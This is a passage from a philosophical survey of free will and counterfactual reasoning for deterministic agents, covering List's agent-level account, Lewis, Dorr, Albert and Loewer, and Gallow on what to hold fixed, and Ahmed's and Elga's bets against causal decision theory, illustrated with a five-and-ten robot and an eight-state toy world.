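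The model doesn't show that this kind of possibility is the one that matters for free will, so List argues for that separately. Economists and psychologists explain what people do by supposing that people choose among several options. Since these explanations are indispensable, List thinks we should believe in the options, just as we believe in electrons because physics can't do without them. He also argues that an undetermined choice need not be a matter of luck, because having several options is different from choosing at random. An agent can choose tea because it prefers tea, even though it could have chosen coffee.

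### Is the coffee really available?

Suppose the person's actual physical state at 8:00 is a. *No Easy Compatibilism* objects that this person was always going to make tea. States c and d would have led to coffee, but the person was in neither. The paper compares this to a video game in which several strings of code can produce the same scene on the screen. The player thinks that either of two scenes could come next. If the player learned which string was running, and that it leads to only one of those scenes, they would be right to conclude that there was no real alternative. To keep the alternative, List has to let some of the physical past or some of the laws vary. The paper criticizes him for doing this without saying so, whereas older compatibilists do it openly and defend it.

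List has answered the charge that higher-level possibilities merely reflect our ignorance. He says the definition of agent-level indeterminism doesn't mention physical states, so objecting that the physical state fixes the outcome only repeats what he already accepts. He adds that there may be no bottom level to appeal to. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is coherent. But the objection needs only one lower level, not necessarily the bottom one, at which the person's actual state leads to tea. Knowles has a better reply, which is to admit to holding less fixed and then argue for doing so.

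Wright criticizes List's separate argument from the social sciences. Economists posit options to explain behaviour, but a notion of options that is good enough for explaining behaviour may not be good enough for justifying blame. Similarly, an anthropologist can explain a religious practice by describing the worshippers' beliefs without showing that any of them are true. Wright also argues that physical facts bear on what agents can do. If determinism is true and you spent Saturday in London, the atoms of your body could not have been in Manchester that day, and you could not have been there without them.

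List would say that this argument shifts from one sense of "could" to another, so Wright supports it with an example. A deterministic device fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom passes through, and a green light if it misses. Someone who sees only the lights will say that either could come on. But if an added detector measures an atom's path after firing and shows that it will go through, it seems wrong to keep saying that the green light could come on this time.

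The example is persuasive about lights, but the same reasoning creates a problem for an agent that makes choices. Suppose the second machine, which is to the robot what the detector is to the atom, announces that the register holds "ten". If the robot then removes "take the five" from its options, it has nothing left to compare the ten with. An agent that chooses by comparing options needs a set of options that doesn't shrink when it learns what it is about to do. McCarthy and Hayes's cut provides one because it ignores whatever normally drives the output lines. List's account does not, because his agent-level states include the agent's macroscopic surroundings. A reliable announcement made out loud would therefore divide "deciding" into two smaller states with one successor each.

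### The robot on List's account

The robot has a problem even without an announcement. Suppose its agent-level state is that it sees a five and a ten and wants the larger amount. Many patterns of voltages realise this state, but in every history in which the chip works, they all lead the robot to take the ten, so it can't take the five. List accepts this kind of conclusion. He says that determinism at the level of agency would rule out free will, but he thinks our best theories of human behaviour are not deterministic.

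Knowles argues that this gets the theory of choice wrong. Decision theorists specify an agent's options before its preferences, which is how they can ask what someone should do who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. List instead holds the preferences fixed when working out what the options are. If preferences and beliefs turned out always to determine choices, economists would presumably look for the laws involved rather than conclude that nobody had ever had options. The robot's preferences and beliefs do determine its choice, and its designer still has to give it two options.

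A few histories lead from the robot's state to its taking the five, and in these a stray particle flips a bit in the register. The particle's path makes no difference to the agent-level state beforehand, so by List's definition the robot can take the five, though for a reason that has nothing to do with choosing it. If the robot looked at these histories to see what taking the five would be like, it would find damaged chips and might conclude that the five is dangerous. The agent in MIRI's example, which could go right only if a cosmic ray hit it, makes the same mistake.

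The same difficulty arises with outcomes in the kitchen example. Suppose a scanner records the person's exact brain state at 8:00 but shows the result only afterwards. In histories 3 and 4 the recorded state is c or d, so if we use the table to work out the consequences of making coffee, they include a different scan. A person who would win a prize for a scan of c or d would then have a reason to make coffee. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether that is a good reason, and List's account of levels does not address their disagreement.

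### Free will in AI systems

In 2025, List applied the account to AI. The state of a system's logic gates determines what it does next, but its beliefs and goals may leave several actions open. Being predictable doesn't rule out alternatives. List avoids alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still makes the choice.

List does not attribute free will to every program that picks the best option. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the highest-scoring move, or as a device that turns each board position into the next. Since the second description is simpler and works as well, List withholds free will from the chess computer, and from a thermostat for the same reason. The five-and-ten robot is simpler than a chess computer, so it doesn't qualify either. List is open to attributing free will to systems so complex that only an explanation in terms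 of goals and choices is practical. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela applied the same three conditions (goal-directed agency, genuine choices and control over actions) to two agents built on large language models and found that they met all three.

McCarthy gives the opposite verdict on chess because he judges a program by how it works inside. A chess program that looks ahead and compares the results of different moves has free will in his simple sense, while one that plays the same moves from a stored table does not. A designer will find this test more useful, because a machine that decides by comparing options still needs to compare them after an engineer finds a simpler way to describe the machine.

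*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, objects that List conflates functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without supervision, with a stronger free will that can ground responsibility. The stronger kind requires an agent to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which they think takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. They think all current AI systems have only functional autonomy. They fear that developers who accept List's view will escape blame by claiming that "the system decided, not us".

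Part of this criticism misreads List. He says explicitly that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility, and that a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought. *The Pragmatist Approach* also says he treats higher-level descriptions as mere summaries with no causal force, but he argues at length that they pick out real causes. The worry about developers is reasonable, but it is about who should answer for an AI system's acts. Even a system with only functional autonomy has to compare possible actions, including ones it won't take. A designer who accepted the whole critique would still have to tell the system what each action would lead to.

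## What to hold fixed when the laws are deterministic

To tell a system what an action would lead to, a designer has to describe a world in which the system takes that action. Under determinism, unless the system really is going to take it, that world must differ from ours in its past or its laws, and philosophers disagree about how to handle this. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents the problem as four claims that all look true but can't all be. For an agent that took the ten, they are:

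1. If it had taken the five, no law of nature would have been broken.
2. If it had taken the five, the universe would have begun in the same state.
3. If it had taken the five, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If Q would be true were P true, and R would be too, and Q and R together guarantee S, then S would also be true were P true.

A toy world with eight states, numbered 0 to 7, shows the conflict. Its law is to add 3 at each step and subtract 8 if the result is 8 or more. It starts at 0, so it runs 0, 3, 6, 1, 4 and so on. At step 2, the agent takes the ten if the state is 4 or more, and the five otherwise. The state is 6, so the agent takes the ten. The starting state and the law together guarantee that the state at step 2 is 6. By claims 1, 2 and 4, if the agent had taken the five, the state would still have been 6 and the agent would have taken the ten. The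 same reasoning preserves every other truth, so claim 3 fails.

Giving up claim 3 would make every option equally good, because nothing would depend on which one the agent took. Gallow gives up claim 4, David Lewis gives up claim 1, and Cian Dorr, David Albert and Barry Loewer give up claim 2. The table shows what giving up claim 1 or claim 2 does to the toy world.

| History | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
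|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ("ten") | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| "Five": same start, law broken once | 0 | 3 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 3, 4, 5 or 6 |
| "Five": same law, any start | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 5, 6, 7 or 0 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 3, 4, 5 or 6 |
| "Five": same law, start below 4 | 2 or 3 | 5 or 6 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 |

### Lewis: a small miracle just before the act

Lewis keeps the past and lets the law fail once, shortly before the act. He calls such a failure a miracle, meaning an event that breaks a law of the actual world. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, derives this from a ranking of possible worlds by their similarity to ours. In order of importance, the most similar worlds

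1. avoid big, widespread miracles;
2. match our world exactly over as large a region of space and time as possible;
3. avoid even small, local miracles.

Lewis's ranking of worlds gives approximate similarity little or no weight. He needed this to answer Kit Fine's objection to an earlier version of the theory. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war, yet a world where he presses it and the launch somehow fails looks more like ours than a world at war does. On Lewis's ranking, the failed launch doesn't bring a world closer to ours, because Nixon's press would still have left traces, such as light that travels 186,000 miles in the first second, and so the match with our world would not be exact. Lewis thought that only a big miracle could erase all the traces, whereas a small miracle in Nixon's brain is enough to preserve an exact match up to the moment before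 he presses.

Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that in many ordinary cases this ranking fails to give the result that the future depends on the present and the past doesn't. The toy world shows how this can happen. Suppose the history starts 2, 5, 0, and the agent takes the five at step 2. The law would then give 3, but a miracle gives 1 instead, and the history continues 1, 4, 7 and so on, as the actual one does. This history contains one miracle, as Lewis's preferred history does, but it matches the actual world at every step from step 3 onwards, while Lewis's is sure to match it only at the start and step 1. It is therefore the more similar of the two by his second criterion. So if the agent had taken the five, the past would have been different and everything from step 3 onwards would have been the same.

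In *Counterfactuals and the second law*, Loewer explains why Lewis can't save his ranking by replying that the toy world is too simple to contain traces. The laws of motion allow a world in which scattered particles assemble by chance into Nixon pressing the button. After one small miracle, that world matches our entire future, including all our records of a past it never had. Jonathan Bennett avoids the problem by stipulating that the counterfactual world departs from ours shortly before the act. Loewer objects that this assumes the difference between past and future that Lewis hoped to explain. A designer can still adopt Bennett's rule, because the robot can use it without an explanation of time's direction.

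Lewis also used miracles to answer van Inwagen's consequence argument, which relies on the premise that nobody has a choice about the laws. He distinguished two abilities:

- the ability to break a law, by doing something that would itself be or cause a law-breaking event;
- the ability to do something such that, if one did it, a law would have been broken.

An agent that could move its arm faster than light would have the first ability. Lewis thought that an agent whose acts are determined needs only the second. In the toy world, the law fails between step 1 and step 2. This failure leads to the act of taking the five, but the act doesn't cause the failure.

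If "no choice about the laws" rules out only the first ability, Lewis can accept the premise, but then the argument is invalid. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) gives a counterexample. Polly can raise her arm but doesn't, and Quentin is asleep, which she can't influence. Nothing she can do would by itself conflict with "Quentin is asleep" or with "Polly raises her arm if and only if Quentin is awake". Both sentences are true, and together they entail that she doesn't raise her arm, even though she can.

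Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, agrees with Lewis that acting freely in a deterministic world doesn't require an ability to perform miracles. But she argues that his own view of laws means he can't show that we lack that ability. She would solve this problem with a broadly conditional account of abilities.

### Dorr: a slightly different past all the way back

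Dorr thinks that allowing miracles has worse consequences than Lewis realised. Suppose that Frank has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true and deterministic. If the past would have been the same whatever anybody did, then any departure from what actually happened would have made the law false. So if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, his life's work would have been a mistake. Frank could also be glad, rather than regretful, about any foolish thing he did, because if he had acted differently, his career would have been wasted.

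Frank's opponent Nancy is worse off. She has spent her career attacking the law, and now that Frank has convinced her it's true, she wishes above all that she had been right. If she ranks options by what would happen if she took them, she'll think that any act other than the one she will perform would have made her right. As soon as she expects to choose one option, another looks better, so she can never settle on a choice. An embedded agent that predicts its own acts and cares whether its physics is correct could get stuck in the same way.

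A similar case against changing the past is hard to construct, because a fact about the early universe that settled whether there was a glass on a lectern would have to specify the distances between particles to an enormous number of decimal places. Nobody could have an opinion about such a fact or spend a career defending it, as people can with a simple law. Dorr takes this difference as a reason to hold the laws fixed.

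In the toy world, keeping the law means that the start would have been 2, 3, 4 or 5. These changes look large only because there are so few states. In realistic theories the state varies continuously and small differences usually grow fast. A difference of one billionth that doubles at every step grows to about 1 in thirty steps. Dorr argues that, as a result, for each number on a roulette wheel there are lawful histories that stay very close to ours until the wheel spins and in which the ball lands on that number. The same goes for the firing of neurons. If a person had blinked when they didn't, the past would have been different all the way back, but until shortly before the blink the differences would have been microscopic.

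We can't always hold fixed the approximate history of the whole world. No lawful history could stay close to ours until yesterday and then have a big comet hit Washington, because the comet would have had to be on its way for weeks or years. Dorr suggests that we can still hold fixed the approximate history of the Earth, including what astronomers saw, while letting the comet's path vary.

An obvious objection is that acts would then cause changes in the past. Dorr replies that Lewis faces the same objection, because on his view, if we had acted differently, a miracle would have occurred shortly beforehand, so the recent past also depends on what we do. Both therefore have to say that one thing can depend on another without being its effect. Dorr accepts such dependence even where no signal passes between the two. If the universe began mirror-symmetric and the laws preserve the symmetry,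 then if we had acted differently, our mirror counterparts would have too.

### Albert and Loewer: probabilities over microstates

Albert and Loewer also keep the laws, but they give probabilities for what would happen instead of a list of possible histories. Their account, which they call the Mentaculus, has three ingredients:

1. the deterministic laws of motion;
2. the *Past Hypothesis*, which says that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy;
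3. a uniform probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that beginning.

Entropy measures how many microstates share a macrostate. The laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. So without the Past Hypothesis, the statistics that predict that an ice cube in warm water will melt also imply that it almost certainly formed out of lukewarm water. Let M be the macrostate at the time of a decision D. Loewer's rule is that "if I were to decide D, the probability of B would be x" is true if and only if

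P(B | M and D) = x

where P already takes the three ingredients into account. Stradis (2022), in *Backward Causation*, describes the calculation step by step. Spread the probability evenly over the microstates in the relevant macrostate, discard those that didn't evolve from the low-entropy beginning, run the rest forwards or backwards under the laws, and find the proportion in which B happens.

In the toy world, "the start is below 4" can stand in for the low-entropy beginning, with no further coarse information. The starts 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4. "Five" leaves 2 and 3, with probability 1/2 each, and these lead to states 3 and 4 at step 3. "Ten" leaves 0 and 1, which lead to 1 and 2. Now suppose the agent gets a twenty-dollar bonus if the state at step 3 is 4 or more:

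- "five" is worth 5 + 1/2 × 20 = 15 dollars
- "ten" is worth 10 + 0 × 20 = 10 dollars

If all eight starts were allowed, "five" would leave starts 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the chance of the bonus would be 3/4. So what we should expect from an act depends on which starts we assume are possible.

The start still varies with the act, since "five" goes with 2 or 3 and "ten" with 0 or 1. Loewer accepts that different decisions go with different microscopic pasts but denies that this gives anyone control over the past. Control would require the agent to know of a correlation between deciding that something be so and its being so, and Loewer thinks no microscopic fact about our past meets this condition. The agent in the toy world does know of such a correlation, so Loewer's reply depends on how complicated the real world is.

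Albert and Loewer use records to explain why the large-scale past hardly depends on present decisions. *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (Loew 2016) gives the example of a past trip to Paris. Memories, photographs and credit card receipts all record the trip. A different decision now would change only a small part of the brain and leave the other records unchanged, so the trip remains very probable whatever one decides. Future events have no such records, so decisions can make a large difference to their probabilities.

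### When the decision is itself the record

Mathias Frisch gives a case, quoted by Loew, in which records don't help. A pianist isn't sure whether he is playing a repeated section for the first or second time. He decides to play the second ending. Experience has taught him that such decisions are good evidence of where he is in the piece, so the decision is itself a record of his having already played the section once. On the statistical account, whether he has already played it depends on what he now decides, but few people would say that he can bring it about that he has.

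The weak battery that makes robots take the five raises the same problem. Unless M already includes the battery's state, Loewer's rule implies that a healthy battery would be more likely if the robot took the ten.

Past events with no surviving records raise another problem. Suppose Atlantis existed but left no large-scale traces. Most microstates compatible with our present evidence have no Atlantis in their past, so if someone who kept still had snapped their fingers instead, Atlantis would probably never have existed. Albert answers that nobody could ever know when they were in such a situation. Loew points out that this kind of ignorance would keep us from controlling the past just as well without the Past Hypothesis, so the hypothesis doesn't help explain why we can't control it. Stradis adds that the past is full of minor events, like a carp splashing in the Yangtze during the Tang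 dynasty, that would all seem to depend on what we do now. Stradis proposes that records of these events persist in a scattered form that nobody notices. Dorr avoids the problem by holding fixed the approximate history itself, whether or not anything recorded it.

Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, questions the method more generally. Albert and Loewer try to derive the difference between past and future from the physics instead of building it into their rule. Fernandes replies that the world contains many asymmetries in time, and that a rule that captures one of them hasn't thereby captured the right one. She thinks a rule for counterfactuals has to be justified by what counterfactuals are used for, and that they have two uses. One is reasoning about evidence. If your friend Clare had failed to turn up at the café, some mishap would have delayed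 her, and she would have texted you to explain. The other is working out what one can control, where reasoning back to the mishap would be a mistake.

For evidential purposes, Fernandes rewinds to the latest time at which the act and its absence were both reasonably probable, ideally about 0.5 each, and works out the probabilities from there. Applied to the five-and-ten robot, her rule might mean rewinding to before anyone wrote the program. That would be a sensible way to explain why a robot had taken the five, but it isn't obviously the right way for the robot to choose.

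### Gallow: keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow keeps claims 1 and 2 by changing how we evaluate counterfactuals. We intervene on the act in a causal model, holding fixed everything the act doesn't influence, rather than look for a complete world in which the agent acts differently. Suppose you turn down a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. If you had taken the bet, you would have won, because betting doesn't influence the coin.

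In the toy world, one model can contain the start and the act. Setting the act to "five" leaves the start at 0, so claim 2 is true. Another model can contain the act and whether the law holds. Setting the act to "five" leaves the law unbroken, so claim 1 is true. But no legitimate model contains all three variables, because Gallow requires that every combination of their values be possible, and the act can't be "five" if the start is 0 and the law is unbroken. On this account, we therefore can't combine claims 1 and 2 to conclude that the agent would have taken the ten, and claim 4 fails.

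A drawback of Gallow's theory is that it leaves some questions without an answer. Ordinary logic seems to imply that if the agent had taken the five, either the start would have been different or the law would have been broken. On Gallow's theory, this claim is neither true nor false, because no model contains the variables needed to evaluate it. Gallow thinks this is acceptable, since it's unclear whether anyone controls the combination of past and laws. The same gap matters in the next section, for bets designed to exploit these accounts.

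Gallow also has to show that acts don't influence the start. On his definition, an act influences the start only if the start is a function of the act across all the possibilities that aren't too different from actuality. "Ten" is compatible with a start of 0 and a start of 1, so the exact start isn't a function of the act. But the result depends on how we describe the start. Across all lawful histories, whether the start was one of 2, 3, 4 and 5 is a function of the act. If "not too different" means lawful, Gallow's definition implies that the act influences that fact about the start. A designer who used the definition to build a model automatically would have to restrict which descriptions of the past could serve as variables.

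### What the robot could use

The four accounts also disagree about what the second machine would have read. Lewis's ranking puts the small miracle as late as possible, because that preserves the longest exact match. The miracle therefore comes after the reading, so the second machine has still read "ten". This answer is definite, but it treats every act as a one-off anomaly, even an act that is really habitual, like the would-be security guard's stealing.

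Dorr lets context settle how far back the counterfactual history departs from the actual one. When Fred says on the phone that he would hug Mary if he were there, Dorr prefers to suppose an earlier and more ordinary departure, rather than a freak gust of air that had just carried him to her. For the robot, the latest lawful route to the five is a fault in the chip. A more ordinary route might be a programmer writing a different comparison, and on that route the second machine reads "five". But a robot deciding alone has no conversation to supply the context.

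Loewer assumes that the macrostate of a person's brain leaves several decisions open, and even that they are equally likely. Engineers design chips so that the macrostate almost always settles the decision. The few microstates that send the arm to the five mostly involve faults, so P(B | M and "five") is mostly the probability of B when the robot is malfunctioning, as in MIRI's cosmic-ray example.

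| | Covers untaken options | Computable by the robot | No credit for what the act doesn't affect | Says what else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Yes | Not as defined | Passes for most of the past, fails for the laws | Yes, but holds the second machine's reading fixed |
| Dorr | Yes | Roughly | Fails for the microscopic past | Only once context fixes how far back to go |
| Albert and Loewer | Poorly, if the chip is reliable | Yes, approximately | Fails when the decision is a record | Yes, as probabilities |
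| Gallow | Yes, where a model exists | Yes, given the model | Passes, given suitable variables | Yes, except for past and laws together |

No machine could know enough to apply Lewis's definition, since finding the longest exact match requires knowing the exact state of the world. The same is true of Albert's own definition as Stradis reconstructs it, in which the single nearest microstate determines whether a counterfactual is true. Using Loewer's probabilities requires much less knowledge. A person who knows that fresh snow melts above freezing already knows roughly what the full calculation would give, even if they have never heard of statistical mechanics.

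Gallow's account is the easiest for a robot to use, but somebody has to supply the causal model. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation* (Heitmann 2024) describes a way to reconstruct a causal graph from Loewer's probabilities, and this method could in principle provide the model. The designer would still have to decide which variable in the graph represents the robot's choice.

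## Bets that trap an agent who believes in determinism

What a robot does now has no effect on the distant past or the laws of physics, so a robot that follows causal decision theory should hold both fixed when it compares its options. Under determinism it can't, because the actual past and laws together allow only the act it will perform. The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this conflict into two bets. In one, causal decision theory recommends the option certain to lose, and in the other it permits the agent to bet against a theory it firmly believes.

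### A bet on the past

In Ahmed's draft *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a character called Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. Whether P is true depends only on what the world was like on that day, because "the actual laws" refers to our laws even when we describe a world that breaks them. In the eight-state toy world, starting in state 2, 3, 4 or 5 leads to taking the five. The equivalent of P there is "the world started in state 2, 3, 4 or 5".

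Suzie is certain that determinism is true, and also that she is free in whatever sense makes it worth deliberating. Let p be her probability for P. Lewis's account keeps the distant past the same whichever act she supposes, so P has probability p either way, and the causal scores are

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 scores 9 dollars more whatever p is, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if Suzie raises her hand, the past and the laws determined that she would raise it, so P is false and she loses a dollar. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she gains a dollar. She can work this out in advance. A bookmaker could take a dollar from her every day by offering her the same choice.

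Bet 1 pays 10 dollars only if Suzie raises her hand when the past and the laws determined that she would lower it. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting, at ten to one, that the laws of nature are about to fail.

This problem remains even if everyone accepts that Suzie's decision moves her hand, and that her hand would have moved differently if she had decided differently. Her mistake comes later, when she works out what each movement would pay. The counterfactual "If I raised my hand, P would be true" may be true, and it correctly reflects that her hand has no influence on the year 10 million BC. But whenever someone in her position raises a hand, P is false. Similarly, a designer could know exactly how a robot's evaluation moves its arm and still give the robot counterfactuals that lead to a certain loss.

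A causal decision theorist could reply that Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor has the same structure, and that two-boxers already accept ending up poorer. Ahmed answers that many thoughtful people take both boxes, while everyone who has heard Suzie's case prefers Bet 2, including the causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory implies otherwise. He adds that belief in an infallible predictor is eccentric, whereas "some of my best friends are soft determinists", meaning compatibilists who accept determinism.

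Another reply is that Suzie's act does influence the past. Some philosophers define a cause as something an agent could use to control something else, and by that definition her act may be a cause of P. Ahmed objects that every act would then affect all of its own causes, however long ago they occurred.

Giving up determinism doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the laws make it only 80 per cent likely that some proposition Q about the past matches Suzie's act in the way P did. Bet 1 now pays 3 dollars if Q is true and costs 1 if it is false, while Bet 2 pays 1 if Q is true and costs 3 if it is false. Bet 1 is still better whether Q is true or false. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, Q is only 20 per cent likely, so the bet's expected value is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.20 dollars. If she takes Bet 2, Q is 80 per cent likely and the expected value is 0.20 dollars. This version is less damaging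 to causal decision theory, because it closely resembles an ordinary Newcomb problem with a mediocre predictor.

### A bet on the laws

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) presents Ahmed's other bet as the choice of a scientist finishing a paper. The scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, is true, and must either endorse or deny it. Being right is worth a dollar, and nothing else matters.

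| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | $1 | $0 |
| Deny L | $0 | $1 |

Suppose the scientist's probability for L is 0.99, and let q be the probability of endorsing L, which doesn't depend on whether L is true. Suppose also that if L is in fact false, it would be false whatever the scientist did. With Lewis's counterfactuals, the causal rule then has three cases to add up:

| What is actually the case | Probability | Endorsing would pay | Denying would pay |
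|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and the scientist endorses it | 0.99q | $1 | $1 |
| L is true and the scientist denies it | 0.99(1 − q) | $0 | $0 |
| L is false | 0.01 | $0 | $1 |

In the first row, denying L would have taken a miracle, so L would have been false and the denial correct. In the second row, endorsing L would have taken a miracle, so the endorsement would have been wrong. Endorsing therefore scores 0.99q and denying scores 0.99q + 0.01. Under the causal rule, denying is better by a cent, although a scientist who denies L has a 99 per cent chance of getting nothing.

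Dorr's account, which keeps the laws and lets the microscopic past vary, gives the sensible answer to both bets, but it also fails when the bets are changed slightly. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, keeps Suzie's payoffs but changes P to the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, would determine that she lowers her hand given yesterday's *actual* state. On Dorr's account the laws don't vary with her act, so the truth of this P doesn't either, and Bet 1 again ranks higher. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a scientist who is nearly certain that the universe was once in one exact state. Dorr's counterfactuals permit the scientist to deny that the universe was ever in that state, because the state would have been different if the scientist had acted differently.

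### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no reading of "if" in a very broad family lets causal decision theory handle these cases. On each of these readings, the value of an option is its expected value under the probabilities an agent gets by supposing that it takes the option. The agent can do this supposing by conditional probability, by counterfactuals or in some way nobody has thought of yet, as long as the results are proper probabilities and the act itself is certain.

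Elga considers two choices with the same two acts and the same beliefs. In the first, you endorse L by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. In the second, you care about two things. You would greatly like H to be true, where H says that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that you raise your hand. You would also slightly prefer to keep your hand down. If these are worth M and T, the payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem:

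| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand ("one box") | M | 0 |
| Keep hand down ("two boxes") | M + T | T |

A causal decision theorist should want to endorse L in the first choice and take "two boxes" in the second. Write the probabilities under each supposition as follows:

| Supposing that you | H and L | H, not L | L, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
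| Keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and L together guarantee that you raise your hand, and L without H guarantees that you don't.

1. Endorsing L wins with probability a, and denying it wins with probability d + f. To prefer endorsing, you need a > d + f, and so a > d.
2. Raising your hand in the second choice is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. To prefer "two boxes" however large M is and however small T is, you need a + b ≤ d, and so a ≤ d.
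3. These requirements contradict each other.

Elga also shows that nobody who thinks L more likely than not can hold both H and L fixed across the two acts. If H is fixed, it has the same probability in both rows, so a + b = d. If L is fixed too, a = e. The second row adds up to 1, so 2a + b + f = 1, which means that a, the probability of L, is at most 1/2.

The proof does not apply to Gallow's causal models because they never produce a single set of probabilities for the past, the laws and the act. The drawback is that if a prize depends on the past and the laws together, no model determines what an act would pay.

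Elga does not choose between the ways out. He notes that a theory could hold the laws fixed in one context and the past in another, but that it would be hard to say how such a theory should handle a single choice that combines both bets.

### Discarding outcomes that break the laws

Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce suggested that an agent in Suzie's position has no real decision to make, so causal decision theory can't give her bad advice. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that people in such cases can still choose well or badly. In one example, Barbara is almost certain of a hypothesis on which the first option loses 100 dollars, and Ian is almost certain of one on which it wins 200. Each hypothesis determines what they will do, but it would be odd to give them the same advice, or no advice. The "no decision" reply is even less useful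 to a robot's designer, because the robot has to do something when someone offers it the bets.

Sandgren and Williamson propose ignoring any outcome that the agent knows would break the laws, rescaling the remaining probabilities and then applying the causal rule. The only outcomes left for Suzie are losing 1 dollar on Bet 1 and winning 1 dollar on Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. Ahmed had argued that a causal theory can't drop the two law-breaking outcomes, because it must give weight to whatever would happen if the agent acted otherwise. Sandgren and Williamson reply that a counterfactual can be true and still irrelevant to a decision.

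The proposal is less clear when the agent is only 99 per cent sure that an outcome would break the laws. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether to require certainty or set a threshold, which could look arbitrary. Kment adds a case in which the proposal doesn't help. Someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 40 per cent chance of heads. Bet 1 wins a dollar if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 wins a dollar if P is true *and* it landed tails. Given determinism, P is false if Suzie takes Bet 1, so she has a 40 per cent chance of winning with Bet 1 and a 60 per cent chance with Bet 2. But she could win or lose either bet without breaking the laws, so the proposal gives her no outcomes to ignore. If p is the probability of P, the rule scores Bet 1 at 0.6p + 0.4 and Bet 2 at 0.6p, so it favours Bet 1, the worse bet.

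Williamson and Sandgren have two further proposals for the bet on the laws. One adds *impossible worlds* to Lewis's account. If L and the past determine that the scientist endorses L, the nearest world in which the scientist denies it has the same past and the same laws, and the denial happens anyway. The truth of L then no longer depends on the act, so endorsing scores 0.99 and denying 0.01. The drawback is that the theory must assign values to contradictory situations. It also needs a rule to keep the contradictions small, since otherwise the nearest world where the scientist denies L might be one where the scientist also endorses it.

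The other proposal keeps to possible worlds and takes the bet to be about *the actual world*. If the scientist had acted differently, a law would have failed in that other world, but it would still be true that our world obeys L. Scientists seem to mean the actual world when they argue about the laws. Williamson and Sandgren deny that a bet about whichever world would result from the act is a coherent decision.

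Neither proposal helps Suzie, because both make P as independent of her act as L is of the scientist's. They can also make things worse. Suppose a bet costs 10 dollars if you actually take it and pays 100 if you actually don't. If "actually" keeps referring to our world, someone who rarely gambles will think it very likely that the bet would pay 100, so by the ordinary causal rule they should take it. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine either proposal with their earlier rule about law-breaking outcomes. Kment objects that this uses two unrelated repairs for what looks like one problem.

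### Mixing the causal and evidential rules

Kment's own theory has a single principle, which is to hold fixed everything that the decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. An agent should also assess each act on the assumption that those facts leave it possible. This leads to a mixture of the two standard rules:

value of A = w × (evidential value of A if the act is predetermined) + (1 − w) × (causal value of A if it isn't)

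Here w is the probability the agent assigns to facts outside its influence settling whether it does A, given that those facts leave A possible. Suzie is certain of determinism, so her w is 1. She uses the evidential rule, under which Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

Under the theory, the right choice in Newcomb's problem also depends on whether the agent believes its act is predetermined. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, as before. If the agent is certain that its act is predetermined, taking one box has the higher expected payoff, by 979,000 dollars. If it is certain that the past and the laws give its act a 99.99 per cent chance but do not guarantee it, taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff, by 1,000 dollars. Kment replies that this jump is reasonable because the relevant probability jumps too. When the act is predetermined, an agent that learns one-boxing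 is possible can infer that it will one-box, and so that the million is probably there, but it can infer nothing from this when both acts are possible.

A stranger result concerns a scientist deciding whether to endorse or deny L, a theory of the laws. Suppose the scientist gives probability 0.6 to "L is true and determines that I deny it", 0.1 to "L is true and determines that I endorse it", and 0.3 to "L is false, and I have a one in seven chance of endorsing it". Assessing endorsement means setting aside the first hypothesis, which leaves a 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 chance of being right. Assessing denial means setting aside the second, which leaves a 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 chance. The scientist should therefore deny L, despite giving it a probability of 0.7. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, since the scientist's act doesn't cause any of the hypotheses to be true. But on the same numbers, scientists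 who endorse L are right 70 per cent of the time and those who deny it only 30 per cent, which is close to the objection to causal decision theory based on Ahmed's bets.

### Context and deliberation

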